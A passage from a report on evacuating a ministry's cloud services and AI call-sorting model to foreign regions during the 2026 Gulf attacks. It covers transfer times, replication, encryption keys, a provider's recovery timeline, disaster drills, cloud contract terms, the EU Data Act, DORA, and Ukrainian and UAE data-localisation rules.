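An interrupted training run is much harder to restart elsewhere. Training changes the weights continually, so the software has to save its progress in checkpoints. A checkpoint for a large model is bigger than the finished model, because a common training method keeps a precise copy of every parameter and two running averages of its recent changes. At four bytes for each of these three values, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters takes up 12 TB, six times the 2 TB of its finished weights. Sending one abroad takes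 about 2 hours 40 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, and sending one every hour would require almost 27 Gbit/s of continuous bandwidth.

Copying less often saves bandwidth but risks losing more work. If 10,000 chips are training and a checkpoint is sent abroad every six hours, an attack can destroy up to 60,000 chip-hours of work. The training data must also be abroad, and it may be far larger than the checkpoint.

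Even with all of that in place, the training run needs thousands of chips connected by a very fast network, because they exchange results at every step. With a tenth of the chips, the run would take roughly ten times as long, and engineers would probably have to reconfigure the software first. Copying the data in advance does not ensure that enough chips will be available abroad. The ministry can usually wait, because the existing model can still sort calls. An RTO of several weeks for training and minutes for inference would be reasonable, and the contract should list training and inference as separate services.

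### How long the copying takes

The shortest possible transfer time is the number of bits divided by the line rate. A byte has eight bits, so 2 TB is 16 trillion bits, and a line that carries 10 billion bits a second needs 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table also shows what happens when congestion leaves only part of the line usable:

| Volume and line | Full rate | Half rate | One tenth of the rate |
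|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB at 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 53 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 500 TB at 10 Gbit/s | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 46 days |
| 10 PB at 100 Gbit/s | 9.3 days | 18.5 days | 93 days |

The weights could be transferred on the evening of a warning, even over a bad line, but the ministry's 500 TB of recordings could not. Transferring 10 PB, the volume Amazon reported for Ukraine, would take more than a week even at ten times the line rate. PrivatBank moved 4 PB in under 45 days, an average of at least 8.2 Gbit/s, so a real evacuation can sustain about that rate, although the bank may have used storage devices for part of the data.

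A line's full speed is hard to reach over long distances because a sender can send only a limited amount of data before it must wait for the receiver to confirm some of it. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, filling a 10 Gbit/s line requires 125 megabytes in transit. Software that allows only 16 megabytes per connection reaches about 1.3 Gbit/s, so the 2 TB of weights take three and a half hours to copy. Running many connections in parallel solves this, but staff should discover the problem before an attack.

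Data that changes has to be copied continually, and a line sized for average traffic can fall behind because changes rarely arrive evenly. A store with 5 TB of changes a day needs about 0.46 Gbit/s on average. If half of those changes arrive within four hours, the store produces almost 1.4 Gbit/s during that time, and a copy abroad fed by a 0.5 Gbit/s line falls as much as seven hours behind. The ministry would then miss its one-hour RPO every day, even with all equipment working normally.

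If someone cuts the only cable, replication stops. After three days, 15 TB of changes are waiting to be copied. Once repaired, a 1 Gbit/s line can send 10.8 TB a day. New changes take up 5 TB of that, so the backlog clears in about two and a half days. The 0.5 Gbit/s line has only 0.4 TB a day to spare and needs more than five weeks. If the home region is destroyed before the repair, all changes made since the cut are lost.

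A second line helps only if it takes a different physical route, since two companies may lease capacity in the same cable. If one of two equal lines fails, the full copy takes twice as long, and the remaining line must still be able to carry the daily changes. The ministry should also set an alarm that goes off when the newest record abroad is too old. Storage devices can be shipped as a last resort, but that also takes time. The three Snowballs for Ukraine took about two and a half days just to arrive. In that time, a 10 Gbit/s line at full rate could have moved the 240 TB they could hold.

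### What can stop a move

Even a complete copy of encrypted data is unusable if the only key is in the lost region. Cloud storage typically encrypts each file with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key held in a key management service. The master key usually stays in one region unless the customer has arranged otherwise, so replication may have copied every file to Frankfurt without the key needed to open it.

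The ministry can avoid this by encrypting the foreign copy under a second master key in the receiving region, or by using a type of key that exists in both regions. It can also hold a key outside the provider's systems, which protects it better against a political cut-off but adds equipment that its own staff must keep running. Each extra key is also one more that could be stolen. The ministry should also check where it keeps its recovery passwords, since a vault in the home region will be lost along with everything else there. At least two people need emergency accounts that work without the home identity service, with credentials stored offline.

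A damaged control plane can leave customers unable to move data that still exists. In the Gulf, the disruption reached AWS's web console and command-line tools as well as storage and virtual machines, according to Network World's *Amazon waives entire month's AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026). Red Hat noted that the console was not working again until the morning of 3 March, when most of the underlying services were still offline. The recovery scripts should therefore send their commands to the receiving region and use images, settings and credentials that are already there, because a script that begins by downloading its instructions from the home region will fail if that region is down.

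Redirecting callers raises a similar problem. Computers store the answer to an address lookup for a time, so some keep trying the dead site after the record has changed. AWS describes a routing service that avoids this by giving callers fixed addresses to connect to, while AWS sends the traffic elsewhere. If a ministry's partners approve addresses by hand, they also wouldn't have to update their firewalls.

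Even regions of the same provider differ. AWS warns in its documentation that features may vary by region, and it keeps a separate guide for its European Sovereign Cloud. AWS extended S3 Vectors, a service for storing the vectors in a retrieval database, to 17 more regions in the spring of 2026, bringing the total to 31, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS. A ministry that relied on the service a few weeks earlier would have had far fewer regions to move to. Chips, machine sizes and model versions can also differ, so the inventory needs a column for each receiving region.

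The inventory may be missing when staff need it. Many organisations use their cloud bill to find out what they run, because it lists nearly everything they pay for and where it runs. In March 2026, Corey Quinn reported in The Register that AWS was waiving a month's charges for the damaged UAE region and removing the usage records too. AWS told customers in an email, quoted by Network World, that no March usage for the region would appear in the two main billing reports. Quinn argued that compliance teams and auditors depend on those records.

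AWS told Network World that it had not deleted anything, but had filtered the usage out of the reports so that customers would not see charges, and that it would supply the data on request. Quinn was right about what customers would see, but the claim of complete removal is overstated if AWS's account is accurate. Network World reported that the waiver covered both damaged regions, although the email it quotes mentions only the UAE.

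The practical harm was probably limited for anyone who thought to open February's report, which the email did not affect and which would list most of what existed on 1 March. A customer who needed the March records during the evacuation would have had to ask AWS for them and wait. A bill also omits much of the information a move requires, such as which services depend on which, who has permission to do what, and whose firewalls must accept the new address. The ministry should export its inventory every night and keep a copy outside both the region and the provider's account.

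### Kong's recovery, hour by hour

Kong's public log gives one of the few detailed timings of a move during the Gulf crisis. The company runs Konnect, a service for managing gateways, which are programs that pass requests between applications. Kong first reported errors at 13:08 UTC on 1 March. Five and a half hours later it said most services had recovered. The errors returned that evening, eased again overnight and came back on the morning of 2 March.

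Kong first mentioned moving to Bahrain at 15:26 that day, more than 26 hours after the first alert. It expected to finish within a few hours, but two hours later it reported that critical AWS services in Bahrain were not responding. Around the same time, it got a temporary, read-only copy of its management system running. Customers' gateways could fetch their settings again and new gateways could connect, but nobody could change any settings.

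The AWS services Kong needed began to respond at about 19:00 UTC. The main management screens were back by 21:35, but changes to user permissions spread slowly until early the next morning. At 05:35 on 3 March, Kong announced that all services had moved. That was about 40 hours after the first alert and 14 hours after the company first mentioned the move. Customers still couldn't see recent analytics, and a debugging tool was not storing new data.

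One address record still pointed to the failed region. It belonged to a tool that some customers use to keep their gateways in sync with Konnect, and those customers got errors until Kong corrected the record at 10:30 on 5 March, more than two days after the announcement. A test that only checked whether the main screens loaded would have missed the problem.

Customers' gateways kept passing traffic throughout because they could do so without the management system. The ministry could copy this design by letting the call-sorting model run on its last known settings when the management tools fail. The temporary read-only system is also worth copying, since many users can go a day without making changes.

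The log does not include how complete Kong's standby was, so it can't be used to judge how fast any of the four arrangements works. Whether Kong beat AWS's 24-hour figure for backup and restore depends on when timing starts. Kong took less than 24 hours from the announcement but about 40 hours from the first error. It may have waited because of the repeated partial recoveries. Customers who followed Red Hat's advice would have waited about as long, because Red Hat recommended another zone in the UAE until late on the afternoon of 2 March and only then suggested leaving the region.

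Kong gained about a month by moving to Bahrain. On 2 April it declared an indefinite outage there and encouraged customers to switch to its systems in the EU, Australia, India or the United States. A ministry should start copying its workloads to a second foreign region on the day it reaches the first.

### Running a drill

A drill should cut the standby off from the home region without disturbing the live service. Network rules at the foreign site can block every connection to the home region, including those to the identity service, the key service, the software store and the pages that hold the recovery instructions. Anything that still depends on the home region will then fail while the people who can repair it are present. The drill leader should also forbid changes to user permissions and address records, because AWS manages both from Virginia and the plan has to work if Virginia is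 unavailable. One or two of the engineers who know the system best should sit out the drill, since an attack may leave them unreachable.

Staff should time the test from both the first simulated warning or error and the order to move. For each starting point, they should record how long it takes until the foreign site gives its first correct answer, until it can carry the load of the busiest hour, and until the last partner organisation receives a message from it. The difference between the two timings shows how long the ministry took to decide, which a faster line or more standby capacity would not shorten.

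To measure data loss, the ministry can have a small program write a numbered test record to the live database every ten seconds. When the connection is cut, the highest number in the copy abroad shows how much data is missing. The ministry can check the larger stores by comparing file counts and checksums, which are short codes that change if a file has changed.

The ministry should set the pass conditions before the drill begins. For call sorting, it might require the service to answer within 30 minutes of the first warning, the newest test record to date from only seconds before the cut, and the site to handle a full peak load. Staff can also replay a thousand stored calls and compare the results with those from the home site. If the foreign site uses a smaller model, the ministry has to decide in advance how many differences it will accept. Reopening a blocked connection, even for a minute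 to fetch a forgotten password, counts as a failure.

The first drill will probably fail, so it is safest to run it on stored calls. Later drills should send some real calls abroad, perhaps from one district during a quiet hour, with dispatchers ready to sort them by hand. If two sites already share the work and there is no standby to start, AWS suggests testing whether traffic moves away from the failed region and whether the other region can carry all of it.

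A full drill once a year is a sensible minimum, and Estonia tests the restoration of its state data abroad that often. The ministry should repeat the drill after any major change to the service. Between drills, it can restore each new backup as soon as it is complete, but it has to write a script for this because AWS's backup tool does not schedule restores by itself. @IT's *AWS、「AWS App Runer」「Amazon WorkMail」など一部サービスの提供・新規受付終了* (2026) reports that AWS closed its automatic readiness check for recovery to new users from 30 April 2026.

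The drill ends with the return to the home service. Calls that dispatchers handled abroad have created records that the home database lacks, and staff must merge them without overwriting anything newer. The ministry passes once the home service is running again and has all of those records.

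## What standard cloud contracts and exit laws already provide

A provider's standard terms generally let the ministry copy its service abroad but give the provider few duties once a crisis begins. Laws on leaving a cloud provider add some duties, mainly in the EU, but legislators wrote them for customers who switch providers over weeks or months.

### The published terms compared

AWS last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026 and its service terms on 11 May. The location rules below for Microsoft Azure come from Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* as of 13 July 2026. The Azure suspension rule comes from a copy of the customer agreement that a Microsoft partner stored in September 2024, so it may have changed. The Google Cloud column combines service terms from October 2025 with ConductAtlas's summary of Google's 2026 changes to its suspension and termination rights.

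| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the location | Customer, by region | Customer, by "Geo" (a country or larger area), where the service allows it | Customer, by region or group of regions, for listed services |
| When the provider may store data elsewhere | Only if the law or a binding government order requires it | Some services may keep backups outside the Geo | No general right for listed services |
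| Notice of new sub-processors | See data processing addendum | See data processing addendum | See data processing addendum |
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible fraud, breach, non-payment, insolvency | Breaking the usage policy, ignoring an infringement claim | Include a risk of non-payment |
| Help with migration | Support for customers who leave, under EU and UK addenda | Export guides, free data transfer for UK customers who leave | Help with leaving where EU law requires it |
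| Data after termination | 30 days to retrieve it, with exceptions | Kept for 90 days | See data processing addendum |

At a minimum, EU data protection law requires a provider with general permission to use sub-processors to tell the customer about additions in advance so that the customer can object. The law does not fix a number of days. If an outside company that is not yet on the provider's list runs the foreign data centre, the contractual notice period could outlast the crisis, so the ministry should approve that company when it signs the contract.

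None of the terms in the table obliges a provider to move a customer's workloads. In *SaaS Agreements*, a guide to contracts for ready-made online software, Classen advises customers to assume that any service the contract does not list is not included. He adds that service level agreements "almost never cover failover guarantees".

Large customers may have negotiated better terms, but outsiders would rarely find out. AWS's standard agreement bars customers from making public statements about the agreement or their use of the services. It also requires them to keep AWS's confidential information secret for five years after the contract ends.

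One British public-sector contract on AWS terms, published on the government's Contracts Finder site, has a location clause much like the standard one. The buyer selects the region when it creates each account, and AWS "will not alter" that selection. The buyer can request an independent audit report but has no right to inspect the data centres, so a ministry with similar terms could not send its own inspectors to the receiving site before relying on it.

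### A promise not to move data

The usual data residency promise can hinder efforts to rescue a customer's data. AWS promises to keep content in the regions the customer selects, with an exception for legal orders but none for an imminent missile strike. Suppose AWS's engineers learn that a region might be destroyed overnight, know that a hospital has no copy of its records abroad, and have spare storage in Frankfurt. Copying them to Frankfurt would breach the contract, even if doing so saved the records.

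A government could try to use the exception by ordering AWS under emergency powers to copy the ministry's data abroad. No known case has tested this, and AWS might question whether the order created a legal duty or was only a customer's instruction issued as a government order. Permission signed in advance is much safer, and private companies can use it too.

For its main Azure services, Microsoft promises to store data at rest within the Geo the customer has configured. It can therefore move data between countries within a Geo as large as the European Union, but if the Geo is a single country, storing a copy abroad would break the promise.

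Microsoft has even more freedom with Office 365 Education. Schools outside the EU and its European free-trade partners that use the product without a paid residency option agree that Microsoft may store their data anywhere in the EU or North America. The contract would therefore allow Microsoft to move a Gulf school's files to safety without asking the school. Microsoft would first need permission from a customer that had paid to keep its data in one country.

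The customer can still move its own copies. Under AWS's agreement, a customer that adds Frankfurt in its account settings consents to having its content transferred to and stored in that region. The customer is solely responsible for ensuring that the transfer is legal. Even Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep customer data inside Europe, exempts transfers that customers start themselves.

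Customers may also have to make copies they assumed the provider was making. In its data protection addendum, Microsoft states that it keeps copies of customer data in a different place from the main computers, but it makes an exception for two groups of business software, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, in the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. A company in Dubai that keeps its accounts in Dynamics therefore has no contractual assurance of a copy at another site, let alone in another country.

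### Small print that can disable a standby

Microsoft's Azure terms of September 2026 allow it to restrict certain regions to customers located in or near them. If the ministry plans to move its workloads to such a region, it could find during the attack that it cannot create resources there. Running a small service in the region from the start would reveal the restriction early. Regions that AWS has opened only for testing pose a similar problem. AWS (2026) may end access to a test region at any time, does not apply its service level agreements there and warns customers not to process sensitive data in it.

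Microsoft may also delete unused AI models. It may treat a custom model on Azure AI services as an expired subscription, which can lead to deletion, if nobody has called it, changed it or signed in to it for 90 days and it has no current access key. A standby model used only in an annual drill could meet these conditions. A short automatic test call every week would prevent this and confirm that the model still responds. UNCITRAL's notes describe clauses that penalise inactivity as unusual in paid contracts between businesses, so a customer's lawyers may not think to look for one.

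Software licences can limit what a standby may do. Microsoft includes failover rights with some licences for its SQL Server database, but the standby copy may not serve data to users while the main one is running. The customer may run both for brief disaster tests every 90 days. Those rights suit a minimal standby that stays off until the crisis, but the scaled-down running copy that would best suit call sorting would probably need its own full licences.

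Other licence terms matter only when the customer changes provider. AWS customers need specific authorisation to take software they obtained from AWS or its licensors out of AWS, and Microsoft licenses the software inside an Azure service for use only within that service. Moving between AWS regions keeps the software inside AWS, which is one reason relocating with the same provider is quicker.

Some public bodies keep AWS equipment in their own buildings through its Outposts service. AWS normally forbids them to move it, but makes an exception when a move is necessary because of imminent injury or property damage, so a ministry could probably move the racks before an attack. AWS would still own the hardware, however, and would not have assessed the new site, and it does not undertake to get the equipment running again.

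### Suspension, notices and changes to the contract

AWS may suspend an account immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk or could be fraudulent. During a suspension, the customer still owes fees and earns no service credits. An evacuation can look suspicious because staff log in from a new country with emergency accounts, copy everything they can read and start many expensive machines within an hour. There are no published reports of AWS suspending a customer for this in the Gulf, but the ministry could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance whom AWS will telephone before it blocks anything.

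Payment is another weak point, because a war that threatens data centres may also stop banks from sending money abroad. AWS may suspend a customer that breaches its payment obligations. According to ConductAtlas, Google may now suspend a customer that uses certain delayed payment methods when it reasonably expects non-payment, even if no bill is late. After termination, AWS gives customers 30 days to retrieve their content, but only if they have paid everything they owe and AWS did not end the contract for cause. Classen recommends a clause that prohibits the provider from withholding data over unpaid bills. A prepaid balance held outside the country would also help.

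AWS may also end its standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Microsoft and AWS both normally give 12 months' notice before withdrawing a service or an important feature. AWS makes exceptions for emergencies, legal compliance and intellectual property claims, and Microsoft makes them for security, legal or performance reasons. The 12-month notice period therefore does not guarantee that a service will stay available during a war.

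Notice requirements could defeat an otherwise good relocation clause. AWS accepts formal notices from customers only by fax, personal delivery, courier, or registered or certified mail. Notice takes effect immediately if delivered personally, one business day after sending if faxed or sent by overnight courier, and three business days after sending if mailed. If the clause required "notice under this agreement" and the ministry faxed its order on Friday evening, it would take effect on Monday. AWS's own notices count as received as soon as it posts them on its website or emails them, whether or not anyone reads them. The relocation clause needs its own channel, such as a telephone number staffed day and night, with written confirmation afterwards.

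A negotiated clause must also remain in force when the provider changes its standard terms. AWS may modify its customer agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately and binds customers who continue to use the services. Under Google Cloud's (2026) terms filed for a British public procurement scheme, most material changes take effect after 30 days. A customer that disagrees may stop using the services or terminate, but these options are little help to a ministry that depends on the services. The signed amendment should therefore state that only another signed document can change it.

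### The EU Data Act's switching rules

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has given cloud customers a statutory right to leave since 12 September 2025. It overrides contract terms that would hold them, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that it also covers contracts signed before that date. The main rules are in Articles 25 and 29, and a switch runs as follows:

1. The customer gives notice. The contract may not require more than two months.
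2. By the end of the notice period, the customer tells the provider whether it will go to another provider, move to its own computers or simply have its data erased.
3. The transition follows, and normally may not exceed 30 calendar days. The original contract stays in force, and the provider has to give reasonable assistance, maintain the service, warn of known risks to continuity and keep the data secure.
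4. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request and may set a transition of up to seven months. The customer may also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate.
5. For at least 30 days after the transition, the customer can still retrieve its data. The provider then erases it.

Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge no more for the switch than it costs to carry out. After that date, it may not charge for any part of the switch, including transferring the data out.

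None of these provisions would have worked fast enough in the Gulf crisis. If a Bahraini customer with these rights had given two months' notice on 2 March 2026, the day the region began to fail, the notice period would have ended on 2 May and the normal transition on 1 June, weeks after the whole region was lost. With a seven-month transition, the provider's deadline would have fallen in December. The final 30 days for retrieval would have been useless because no readable data remained.

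The two-month notice period is a maximum, however, and a provider can agree to 24 hours. Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act* describes the right as one to switch on "two months' notice or less". Customers also need not wait to copy their data. Oracle's *EU Data Act Addendum* (2025), for example, lets them retrieve content at any time before the switch date, including during the notice period. Oracle also counts its seven-month limit from the day of the notice, so the latest date is two months earlier than if the limit began after a full notice period.

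The Act's definition of "switching" is a larger obstacle. It covers moving to a different provider or to the customer's own premises, as well as the option of erasing the data. A customer that moves from AWS in Warsaw to AWS in Frankfurt is not switching, so it has no right to the assistance in step 3, and the ban on switching charges does not cover AWS's ordinary fees for copying data between its own regions. The Act therefore leaves out the kind of relocation most likely to succeed in a day.

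The Act's switching rules could still help a customer set up a standby service with a second company, if the customer starts early. A ministry worried about being cut off for political reasons could use the transition to have its main provider help build the second service, then keep both. The Act has separate rules on using several providers at once, which allow a provider to recover the cost of transferring data out for that purpose. If the ministry wants to keep its main provider, it should avoid giving a full switching notice, because a completed switch ends the contract.

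### Termination fees, exceptions and proposed changes

A customer may still have to pay early termination fees even if switching charges are banned. Oracle excludes these fees from its definition of switching charges. Unless the order provides otherwise, a departing customer pays a fee equal to everything it would have owed for the rest of the term. On a three-year order at €100,000 a month, a customer that switches at the end of month 14 would owe €2.2 million for the remaining 22 months, in addition to what it pays the new provider.

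CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* has a similar effect. It lets customers of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, leave on two months' notice, but they still owe all fees on active orders. A customer with a long commitment for scarce chips at home could therefore pay twice during an evacuation. UNCITRAL notes that the law may restrict early termination fees for public bodies, so a ministry should check whether such limits apply to it before accepting this kind of term.

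Oracle also requires customers to sign a termination amendment, possibly in the middle of a crisis, and treats the switching notice as withdrawn if nobody signs within 14 days of receiving it. Its addendum applies only if the entity that signed the order is registered and located in the EU. A German bank's Emirati subsidiary would not qualify if it had signed its own order in Dubai, even though the parent in Frankfurt would.

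Lawyers read the exceptions somewhat differently. DLA Piper calls them very limited. It mentions services supplied for a limited test and services whose main features the provider built for one customer and does not sell widely. Kennedys' *From hitch to switch* also lists hosting services and older forms of rented software as outside the rules. The Act's express exceptions are closer to DLA Piper's description, although some traditional hosting may fall outside the Act's definition of a cloud service, which requires a shared pool of resources that customers can expand quickly. A call-sorting system that a supplier built for one ministry might be partly exempt, but the standard cloud machines it runs on should not be.

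In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the switching rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that revises several digital laws. The proposal would exempt smaller providers and providers of custom-made services from many switching duties under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. It would also let smaller providers charge proportionate penalties for early termination. Rented infrastructure, the layer most important for relocation, would remain under the full rules. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *Cloud and Edge Computing Services* (2026), a contract checklist, still gives the limits as two months and 30 days. But anyone with an older contract for custom software should check the text in force when they sign or renew, because the proposal could change in negotiations.

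The Act also requires the Commission to recommend standard contractual clauses for cloud contracts, but they are voluntary and a provider may refuse them. An expert group prepared a set for the Commission in 2025, with separate modules on topics including switching and exit, termination, and security and business continuity. Taylor Wessing's *EU Data Act cloud switching provisions* says many cloud services don't need that much detail. A ministry can still borrow useful wording on assistance and data formats from the switching module. The module's timetable follows the Act, so a relocation clause needs shorter deadlines. It must also cover moves between regions of the same provider.

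### Switching terms in the UK

British customers have narrower rights, which depend largely on what providers have offered. *Continuing to support flexibility and control for UK customers*, by DeVore, a senior lawyer at AWS, describes an addendum that AWS applies automatically to UK customers. The addendum gives them a switching process with defined timelines and reasonable assistance from AWS's support staff. AWS also provides credits for the cost of transferring data out once it confirms that the request qualifies as a switch.

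According to *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, AWS's free-transfer programme is for customers that move all their data off AWS, and AWS confirmed that leaving a single service also qualifies. The programme may not cover individual workloads, so a ministry that moved only its call-sorting system might receive no credit, even if it changed provider.

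Microsoft has said it will give customers 180 days, up from 60, to switch out of its UK data centres for free, and will include customers that leave one Azure service completely. The longer period helps a bank that is moving thousands of applications. In a 24-hour evacuation, the customer needs machines and staff immediately, and charges can be settled later. Neither company's programme provides machines or staff, and neither is meant for a customer that stays with the same provider.

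### Financial firms: DORA and stressed exit

Banks and insurers have stricter duties, which fall mainly on the firms and reach cloud providers through their contracts. In the EU, these duties come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. For services that support critical or important functions, Article 28 requires firms to have exit strategies and to document, test and periodically review their exit plans. A firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching regulations or harming its service to clients. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to transfer its data securely to another provider or back to its own systems.

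Article 30 requires the contract to name the regions or countries where the provider will supply the service and store and process the data. The contract must also oblige the provider to give advance notice of any planned change to these locations. For important functions, it must set an adequate transition period during which the provider continues the service while the firm moves. A bank that wants its provider to move its workloads abroad in a crisis should therefore name the receiving country in the contract from the start. Otherwise the provider would have to announce a new location during an attack, and the bank would have to assess it immediately.

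A transition period helps only if the provider can still supply the service. A contract cannot keep a cloud region running for another three months if drones have destroyed it. DORA's rules on business continuity are more useful in that case. Firms must maintain backups and, except for the smallest, redundant computing capacity. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switchover to the redundant systems. A technical standard under DORA, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, requires firms to consider in these plans the failure of data centres, physical attacks, and political instability in the place where data is stored.

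That nearly requires firms to prepare for an evacuation, but DORA does not oblige most of them to keep their redundant capacity in another country. A bank could put it in a second domestic data centre and meet the text of the rule if its risk assessment supported that choice. After the loss of Bahrain, a supervisor might reasonably examine such an assessment more closely.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Its 2021 supervisory statement SS2/21 distinguishes an orderly exit, which a firm plans for commercial or strategic reasons, from a "stressed exit" after the provider fails or becomes insolvent. The PRA expects firms to plan for both when they outsource important services, and to test the plans where possible. Its options for cloud resilience include using several regions, having a backup provider and being able to bring data or applications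 back in-house, but it does not prescribe one technical solution.

A plan for a stressed exit suits an emergency better than the Data Act's timetable does, because it does not rely on the old provider's help. However, it covers only replacing that provider. A Gulf bank that had prepared only to leave AWS would have overlooked its quickest way out, which was to move to another AWS region. It would still have needed the exit plan in case of a sanctions order against AWS, since changing region would not have helped. British firms must also set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to an important service that they could accept, and remain within it in severe but plausible scenarios. A bank with a one-day tolerance therefore has a regulatory reason to demand a contractual relocation time of less than a day.

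The ministry is not a financial firm, so neither regime binds it. It may still benefit from them, because a provider that already accepts DORA's terms for banks will find it harder to argue that it cannot offer a public customer listed countries, tested exit plans or advance notice of a move.

### What a negotiated contract can add

UNCITRAL's notes are non-binding guidance, but they list several gaps that a negotiated contract can fill. UNCITRAL suggests that the parties settle before signing which content will be exported when the service ends, what changes the licences need, who controls the decryption keys and how long the exit will take. The exported content includes data that the service has produced. In the ministry's case, that might be the model's priority score for each call, which dispatchers would need abroad as much as the caller's address. UNCITRAL also recommends testing before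 signing whether exported data works in another system.

Its discussion of insolvency covers a situation similar to a rush out of a damaged region. When many customers withdraw their data from a failing provider at once, UNCITRAL warns, the provider or its insolvency administrator may limit how much each customer can take out in a given period, or serve customers in the order they ask. A provider could divide the surviving network capacity in the same ways after an attack. With a limit of 1 TB a day, the ministry would need two days to withdraw its 2 TB of model weights. Neither method puts emergency calls ahead of video archives unless the contract or a law provides for it.

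UNCITRAL suggests that a customer may want to end the contract if the provider changes its terms on data location or subcontractors. For relocation, the ministry should likewise be able to leave without a penalty if the provider closes the agreed foreign region or hands it to a different operator, and should learn of the change early enough to build a standby elsewhere. A change in the provider's ownership can raise the same problem, for example if sanctions or national security rules forbid the ministry from dealing with the new owner. UNCITRAL describes advance notice of ownership changes as common.

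The contract can also keep the provider's end-of-service duties in force after a serious breach by the customer. A ministry that missed a payment because its banks were closed could then still recover its records. UNCITRAL also mentions key escrow, in which a third party holds the means of access and releases them automatically if the provider becomes insolvent. The parties could add the loss of the home region as a second ground for release. The escrow agent would then need an office outside the country and staff on duty overnight.

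Many customers will not get such terms. Classen notes that many cloud companies insist on their standard agreement, arguing that low margins and shared services leave no room for negotiation. A small hospital may have to rely on its right to choose a second region and on the copies it keeps there. A government that buys for all its ministries together has a much better chance of getting a signed amendment.

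## Getting legal permission for data and models to leave

A contract amendment between a ministry and its provider cannot override a localisation law. UNCITRAL warns that if the parties try, all or part of the contract may be invalid or unenforceable, and they may face fines or criminal liability. Some laws also forbid contracts with foreign or unaccredited providers, so a ministry subject to one needs permission to hire the provider as well as to send it the data.

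Authorities have lifted or relaxed such restrictions in three ways. Ukraine changed its rules after the invasion, the UAE's central bank gave banks temporary waivers during the Gulf crisis, and some authorities approve moves in advance. A ministry that may have to move its workloads abroad overnight can count only on advance approval.

### Ukraine's change of law

The claim that parliament changed the law a week before the invasion comes from Amazon and from Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister. Panfilovych relays Amazon's statement in *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data from government agencies*, and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua quotes Fedorov as saying the law "allowed for the transfer of registries abroad".

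The text of the law contradicts this. Law 2075-IX, *On Cloud Services*, dated 17 February 2022, forbids public bodies from processing state secrets, restricted internal information or statutory state registers in data centres abroad. It was also not yet in force when Russia invaded, since it took effect on 16 September 2022, according to the digital ministry's regulatory impact analysis of later cloud rules. Fedorov and Amazon may have conflated it with a second law that parliament passed three weeks into the war.

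Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad* reports that on 12 March the Ukrainian cabinet adopted Resolution 263, which let state and local authorities place their systems in cloud storage outside the country. Parliament followed on 15 March with Law 2130-IX. During martial law and for six months afterwards, the law lets public bodies store encrypted backups abroad, including in Ukrainian embassies, move state data to foreign data centres, and run public registers from there. It excludes occupied territory, aggressor states, states under Ukrainian sanctions, and members of customs and military unions with any of those states.

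Law 2130-IX was to take effect the day after its publication, and its first listed publication is dated 30 June 2022, so it apparently came into force on 1 July, three and a half months after the vote. Until then, public bodies had to rely on Resolution 263. The legal basis for any copies sent abroad before 12 March is unclear. Officials may have used their powers under martial law, which began on 24 February, or they may have made the copies first and legalised them later.

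When the February law took effect that September, its ban on foreign hosting appeared to contradict the wartime permission. In a reply to comments on draft cloud rules, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation said the wartime rules still governed cloud use under martial law. A legislature copying this model should say expressly which law prevails, because a provider's lawyers may hesitate if two statutes conflict.

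The permission is also temporary. Public bodies must bring their systems, registers and backups back to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law, which is also when the permission runs out. Vitalii Balashov, a deputy digital minister, says the government is working to make the permission permanent, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Politico article. In June 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to amend the cloud law, but the summary in SUD.UA's *The Cabinet of Ministers approved the draft law* (2026) mentions only changes to definitions, provider documents, contract terms and regulatory powers, not the ban on foreign hosting.

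### Temporary waivers in the UAE

The Central Bank of the UAE normally requires banks to keep customer data in the country. On 10 March 2026, nine days after the first strike on AWS, Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the central bank had issued short-term no-objection certificates. A no-objection certificate is a regulator's statement that it will not object to a particular step, in this case moving some data offshore. Semafor relied on a report in The Banker and did not give the certificates' text or expiry date. It found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf.

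Unlock Blockchain, a trade publication for the crypto industry, describes a narrower arrangement. Unnamed bank executives told it that banks could apply to host disaster recovery systems abroad and that the central bank would decide case by case. The central bank had named no preferred countries and had not changed its policy permanently. Both accounts could be accurate if each certificate followed an individual application, but a bank should not assume it has a waiver because other banks received one.

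Even with a valid certificate, a bank may need its customers' consent. According to Chambers and Partners' *Customer data protection in the UAE banking sector*, a bank needs both the central bank's approval and the customer's prior written consent before it shares confidential customer data abroad. The consent must acknowledge that someone might gain access to the data through foreign legal proceedings. Neither news report explains whether the March certificates waived the consent requirement. A bank would struggle to collect consent from all its customers during an attack, so it should ask for it when they open their accounts.

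The waivers also came too late for any bank records held only in the UAE zone whose data AWS later declared lost.

A second reported waiver has much weaker support. *Middle East Operational Resilience*, published by the law firm Clyde & Co on 7 April 2026, states that the UAE Cybersecurity Council had recently allowed local organisations to store "certain datasets" offshore temporarily, but it gives no date, text or link for the waiver. The UAE Government's summary of the council's National Cloud Security Policy, dated 18 June 2026, has a heading on data location and sovereignty but mentions no such allowance. The council may have issued the waiver privately, and a summary of a permanent policy might well omit a temporary exception. Still, an organisation should not rely on the reported waiver to send restricted data abroad unless it has the council's written permission.

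### Approval before a crisis

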